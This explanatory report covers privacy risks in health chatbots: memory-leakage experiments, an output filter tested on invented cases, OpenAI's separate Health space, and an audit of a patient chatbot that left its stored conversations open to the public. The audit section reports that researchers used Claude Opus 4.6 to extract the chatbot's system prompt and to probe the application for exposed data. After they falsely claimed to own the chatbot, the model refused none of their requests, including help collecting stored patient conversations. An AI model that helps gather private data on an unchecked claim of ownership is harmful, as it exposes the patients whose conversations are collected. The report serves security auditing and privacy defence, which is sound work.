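Kaneko and colleagues got better results with a much simpler measure, telling the assistant not to state, assume or ask users to confirm personal attributes unless the user brought them up. On the two models they tested, leakage fell from 56% to 51% (Qwen) and from 60% to 55% (DeepSeek), about the level without memory. Helpfulness didn't change, and the answers stayed nearly as consistent with earlier conversations. The result was weaker in one check with a stronger model, Kimi K3, which could still infer 58% of the attributes from Qwen's records, down from 62%.

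This experiment comes closest to testing an instruction that Zhan and colleagues' trial didn't try, a line in the system prompt telling a chatbot to hold back. The result is encouraging because any developer could add such a line today. But a health chatbot should sometimes bring up what it remembers. If the man later asks which cold remedy to buy, a good answer may depend on his other medicines, which he may not think to mention. An instruction for health would need an exception for facts that affect safety, and the experiment didn't measure medical safety.

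### An output filter on answers from memory

A filter can also check the answer after the assistant has used its memory. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested such a filter on MemJoin, a set of 288 invented cases. Each case spreads the parts of a secret over several conversations. In one illustration, a user gives the date of an appointment, later mentions a booking code, and then comes across a directory that explains the code. Together these show that the user is attending a counselling programme at a particular clinic on a particular day. The user then asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list.

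The researchers ran the cases through six memory systems, with Qwen3.5-9B writing three answers to each. They counted a case as disclosed if at least two answers linked the user to the service, the place and the date. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, compared with 22.9% when the model received the complete conversations. The rates were lower with the memory systems partly because their searches sometimes missed information needed to make the link.

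A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then filtered the answers. It could leave an answer alone, delete words from it or replace it with a refusal. Across the six systems, the number of answers that gave the whole secret fell from 546 of 5,184 to 5. On the 204 tasks that called for particular content, refusals rose from 10.4% to 13.3% and completion fell from 13.6% to 12.0%. The fall in completion was small enough to be chance, but completion was already so low that this test could easily have missed real damage.

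Yang and colleagues gave the filter information that most filters don't get: who would receive each answer, why they needed it and which kinds of information they were allowed to have. In the terms of Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, the filter only had to enforce norms it had been given. GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the three models that judged whether the filtered answers still disclosed anything, which may have made the result look slightly better than it was.

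The count also leaves out partial disclosures. An answer that mentioned the counselling and the clinic but not the date wouldn't have counted, though most people would think it revealed the secret.

The output filter is still attractive given how the other measures performed. Masking personal details in the stored records eliminated complete disclosures in the two memory systems tested, but at most 3.9% of the content tasks then succeeded. An instruction to protect privacy lowered disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9% in one of those systems and barely changed it in the other (13.9% to 13.2%). The output filter seems the better choice if a developer can tell it who is reading.

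### OpenAI's separate health space

OpenAI separates ChatGPT's memory of health conversations from its other memory. It announced a separate space for these conversations on January 7, 2026, saying that over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Users can connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health, so the space is also a retrieval system that draws on their own health data.

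According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), ChatGPT keeps Health conversations, files and connected apps separate from other chats, and Health has its own memories. A Health conversation may use information from an ordinary chat, such as a recent house move, but ordinary chats can't use anything from Health. Users can view and delete Health memories. An app needs separate permission to connect to Health, even if it is already connected to ChatGPT.

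OpenAI also promises not to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its products, on Health conversations. Its help page *What is ChatGPT Health*, published before the wider launch, extends this promise to the files and memories.

This design is well suited to keeping a fact out of the wrong conversation. If the man had asked about aripiprazole in Health, the memory of his gambling should have stayed there and not led ChatGPT to mention casinos in a holiday budget. The software would only have needed to check where the conversation took place, without having to recognise gambling as sensitive, which most of the filters in the previous two sections can't do.

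The weakness of Health is that people have to start there. ChatGPT suggests moving to Health when someone raises a health topic elsewhere, but by then they have already sent the message, and OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement whether ChatGPT might save it as an ordinary memory. Many disclosures also come up in conversations about something else. Someone who asks for help with an email to their manager about time off for depression may think of it as a work task and see no reason to open Health.

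Health conversations also remain visible in the ordinary chat history. Even if the man's daughter sees no advice about casinos, she could see a conversation called "Aripiprazole and gambling" in the list beside the budget.

The loop that Kaneko and colleagues described could continue within Health, because the chatbot still uses memory there. People might even disclose more, since they may feel freer to talk in a space they believe is private. Nobody seems to have tested this.

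### What rests on OpenAI's word

Outside researchers can check some of the design. They could enter an invented diagnosis in Health and then see whether ChatGPT ever mentions it in ordinary chats. This would be a fair test of the barrier if it were repeated often enough and included both direct and indirect questions. No one seems to have published such a test.

Outsiders can't check other promises, because they can't see how OpenAI stores the conversations or what it trains on. The promise about training covers foundation models. The January announcement doesn't mention smaller models, such as those that filter messages, and it doesn't say whether employees may read Health conversations. OpenAI describes "purpose-built encryption", which should help against a thief who copies the files, but it can't keep the conversations from OpenAI, whose computers have to read a question to answer it.

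In January, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected to this dependence on the company, telling Axios that where HIPAA doesn't apply it is "up to each company to set the rules" (*OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*, 2026). A published promise still offers some protection, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. But OpenAI can change its rules, and a person who has connected ten years of medical records can't undo the access the company has already had.

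OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians helped assess ChatGPT's health answers over two years, considering matters such as clarity and how urgently to send someone to a clinician. They apparently didn't work on the barrier between Health and ordinary chats, so their assessments are useful evidence about the quality of the advice but don't show whether the barrier works.

### Changes since January

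OpenAI opened the space to US adults on the web and iPhones on July 23, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*. Before then, only a small group of early users had access, with a waiting list for everyone else.

The rules may have changed at the same time. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) includes a section headed "Bring your health context into conversations". The heading may refer only to conversations inside Health, or it may mean that users can now let ordinary chats draw on their health information. In the second case, the one-way barrier would now be optional. OpenAI has added a note to the January announcement that sends readers elsewhere for the current product, so the January terms may no longer apply in full.

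OpenAI's main health news since then is about a different product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, which it sells to healthcare organisations. On November 16 it announced new tools for the product, including agents that can operate hospital software (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*).

### Remembering by topic

The health space sorts information by where a person typed it. Zaman and Hoque propose sorting it by subject instead, so that a user could let ChatGPT remember their writing style but never their diagnoses, in any conversation. They also suggest showing a small notice whenever ChatGPT saves a health detail, with a button to undo the save. When they tried ChatGPT, the existing "memory updated" notice didn't always appear.

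A topic rule would catch the email about depression, which the health space could easily miss. The rule would need a classifier that recognises health details even when they include no names or numbers, but a false alarm would do little harm, because users would only have to repeat themselves now and then.

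## A patient chatbot whose stored conversations were open to the public

Stopping a chatbot from remembering diagnoses does little good if its software keeps every conversation and lets strangers read them. *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend* (Madrid-García and Rujas, 2026) describes a public chatbot that did this, although its published description said that it didn't store chat histories. The chatbot answered patients' questions from eight curated documents, including patient education materials and scientific articles.

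The researchers did not name the chatbot, its developers or the disease area it covered. They wanted to avoid helping anyone misuse the weaknesses or needlessly damaging patients' trust in digital health tools.

### How the researchers tested it

The researchers began the audit with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, which they accessed through an ordinary consumer subscription. They used it to try to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and to suggest where else the application might be exposing information. They then checked each suspected weakness by hand, using a web browser's built-in tools, and reported only what they could reproduce. They changed nothing on the system and did not try to identify any users.

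They falsely told Claude that they had built the chatbot, partly to find out whether Claude would object. It refused none of their requests, including one for help collecting the stored conversations. This was one series of requests to one model, so it doesn't show how often Claude or its successors would refuse.

Madrid-García and Rujas write that finding these failures took no specialist skills. That is slightly overstated, because most patients wouldn't know where to look. But a curious person without training could ask an AI model, as the researchers did.

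### What anyone could read

The chatbot generally deflected direct requests for its instructions, but its software sent them to the user's browser with every question, along with the model names and document search settings. An evaluator who judged the chatbot only by its answers would have concluded that it kept its instructions secret.

The instructions were also short and generic. They contained nothing written specifically for patients or for safety, although the published description called them patient-centred and said that AI specialists had validated them.

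Anyone could also reconstruct the full text of all eight documents. This did little harm to patients because the documents were meant to educate them.

The most serious finding was that anyone could read the 1,000 most recent patient conversations without logging in. Each record held a question, the chatbot's answer, the time and a keyword for the topic. The records covered several months and languages. A feature that suggested questions as people typed also sent questions previously submitted by users to their browsers.

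Madrid-García and Rujas told the developers in April 2026, who took the chatbot offline while they worked on it. The paper doesn't report whether the chatbot is back online, whether anyone informed the patients, or whether other people had already read the conversations.

Nobody outside the project can easily check these findings because the researchers published none of the conversations or technical records. That was the right decision for the patients, but it means readers have to rely on two authors' account of one anonymous system. The developers took the chatbot offline, which suggests that the problem was real, but the evidence that they did so also comes from the paper.

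### Why records without names were still sensitive

None of the records contained a direct identifier such as a name. But the chatbot covered one disease area, so using it suggested that a person had one of those diseases or cared for someone who did. People may also ask a chatbot about things they would hesitate to raise with a doctor or a relative, such as a stigmatised symptom or doubts about a treatment.

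The recorded times could link one person's questions together. If the 1,000 records covered five months, the chatbot received about seven questions a day, so two questions in Romanian ten minutes apart would probably come from the same person. For example, a woman might ask whether a medicine is safe in early pregnancy, then whether her husband could tell that she had stopped taking it. If her husband read both questions, he might well recognise her, especially if he remembered that she was awake at that hour.

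Xin and colleagues' attack on medical profiles similarly matched a few known facts to text without names. Under HIPAA's list of identifiers, a US hospital might also have had to remove the times before treating such records as de-identified.

*Evaluation of Cancer Survivors' Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools* reports that some participants had not asked chatbots about their health because they didn't expect privacy, and one worried that a chatbot would pass information to insurers. Another said they would be more comfortable with a button that guaranteed the chatbot wouldn't collect what they typed. The audited chatbot's description falsely offered a similar reassurance.

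### Why vetted documents and output filters could not have helped

The private text was in a store of past conversations, separate from the eight documents. Retrieval is supposed to protect privacy when the documents contain no patient records, and these apparently contained none, but the choice of documents didn't affect the stored conversations. Restricting each search to permitted records wouldn't have helped either, because people could get the conversations without searching the documents.

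An output filter would never have received the stored conversations, because they went from the database to the browser without passing through the model.

Filtering messages before storage would not have been a simple fix either. An identifier detector would have found little to remove. A filter that blocked health disclosures would have excluded nearly every message to a patient chatbot, and a developer can do that more reliably by not saving the messages.

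### Ordinary controls that would have helped

Madrid-García and Rujas propose eight minimum expectations for patient chatbots that use retrieval. They don't rank the expectations, but some would have protected these patients much better than others.

| Expectation | Failure in this chatbot | Enough to keep the conversations private? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep instructions and settings on the server | The software sent them to every user's browser | No, but the conversations would have been harder to find |
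| Require a login for stored data and administrative functions | Anyone could open the conversations | Yes |
| Store only what is necessary, tell users about it, encrypt it and set a date for deleting it | The software kept months of conversations that the description said it didn't keep | Yes, if it stored none |
| Check documents for private material and restrict access to their raw text | Anyone could copy all eight documents | No |
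| Return only the answer and safe citations | Browsers also received raw passages and internal details | No, but it could have kept earlier users' questions out of the suggestions |
| Watch for unusual requests and limit how many each person can make | The conversations stayed open throughout the audit | No, because a single request could return 1,000 records |
| Get an independent review before launch and at intervals afterwards | The chatbot went public with no login on its stored data and a false description | Probably, if the developers acted on it |
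| Test on the assumption that attackers have AI assistants | A consumer AI model helped to find the weaknesses | Probably, if the developers acted on the results |

The developers only needed the server to refuse requests for past conversations from anyone except authorised staff who had logged in. Patients did not necessarily need to log in to use the chatbot. Making them create accounts would attach an email address to every question, which could leave them worse off in a later breach.

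Keeping the settings on the server would have hidden useful information about how the system was organized, but hiding a store of conversations protects it much less than restricting access to it. Somebody may still find it, and AI models make the search easier. Encryption alone would have added little protection, because the server would have decrypted the records for anyone who requested them.

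Storing less is the most dependable protection because it still works when another control fails. If the software had kept no conversations, the missing login would have exposed only some educational documents and technical settings. Developers have good reasons to keep some conversations, such as finding where the chatbot gives wrong answers, but these developers could have kept just a small sample of full conversations for a few weeks. They could have learned what people asked about by counting the keywords the software already gave each question.

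The advice to log queries and monitor them for abuse is somewhat at odds with the advice to store less. A developer can largely avoid the conflict by recording who requested stored data, when, and how many records they received, without saving another copy of what patients wrote. Li (2023), in *Security Implications of AI Chatbots in Health Care*, goes further, arguing that users should be able to find out who accessed their information, when and for what purpose. Such a record might have shown whether strangers had read the conversations before the audit.

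In 2023, Li also recommended access controls, encryption, sharing as little data as possible and independent security audits. Most of the eight expectations are therefore established advice that this chatbot's developers didn't follow. The newer part is the assumption that anyone attacking a small health chatbot has a capable AI assistant.

The same assistants make it easier for developers to run a similar audit on their own chatbot before launch. Developers should fill the chatbot with invented conversations first so that the audit doesn't expose real ones. An outside reviewer is still valuable, because a developer who believes the software stores nothing may not think to look for stored conversations.

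A review also has to cover the whole application, because a chatbot could do very well on accuracy tests and still leave its conversations open to the public. Madrid-García and Rujas cite an analysis in which about 95% of medical language model evaluations focused on accuracy, and they write that published assessments largely left out the security of the surrounding software.

### How common open storage is

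Nobody seems to have measured how many retrieval-based patient chatbots leave their stored conversations open to the public. The closest evidence is *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (Wairimu and Iwaya, 2025), which tested 16 Android apps for medicine, mental health and fitness. Three had databases that anyone with the web address could open without logging in, and one of those apps had over a million installs.

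Another of the three, a much smaller app, exposed the chatbot's prompts and responses, along with access keys for other services. This is probably a second case of the same failure, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the text came from real users or test accounts.

Three out of 16 is 19%. With so few apps, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 46%, and even that range assumes a random sample of health chatbots, which this wasn't. The result shows that the audited chatbot was probably not a rare exception, but it can't be used to estimate a patient's risk.

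Wairimu and Iwaya could run 13 of the apps in their test environment, and the traffic they recorded from those apps was encrypted on its way to the server. But encryption in transit doesn't protect a message once it reaches an open database.

One app's privacy policy mentioned only a payment company and Google's services, but the app's code contained 15 trackers, components that send data about users to other companies. Five of the 16 apps did not fully meet Google Play's rules for privacy policies, mostly because they didn't explain how long they kept data or how they deleted it. Four developers acknowledged the researchers' reports, but the researchers didn't check whether anyone had fixed the problems.

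The same mistake is widespread in small apps outside health, especially those built with AI tools. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes how Crissy Field, a German security company, analyzed 34,545 projects made with the AI tool Lovable that all used the same database service. On a first visit, 24,664 of them sent database entries to people who hadn't logged in. Many of those entries were probably meant to be public, such as lists of products. A better measure of how many projects exposed personal data is the 7,403 (21% of all those analyzed) whose entries included email addresses, though some of those may have been public contact details.

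*Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that another security company, UpGuard, could read 16,326 databases on that service without credentials. More than half held personal data. UpGuard blamed apps built by AI coding agents.

Default settings may explain part of this. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), researchers at the security company Red Access found that some AI tools made new apps public unless the user changed a setting. Someone who wants to help patients but has never run a website could easily miss that setting. Madrid-García and Rujas worry about such developers, but they don't report whether AI wrote any of the chatbot they audited. They say it used a popular open-source framework and warn that settings suitable for a demonstration can become a clinical risk when a developer opens the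 system to patients.

*302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that 302.ai, a general AI service, also had a leak in October that included private conversations and business documents. The news site Cybernews counted more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information among the files, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), though nobody has confirmed malicious access.
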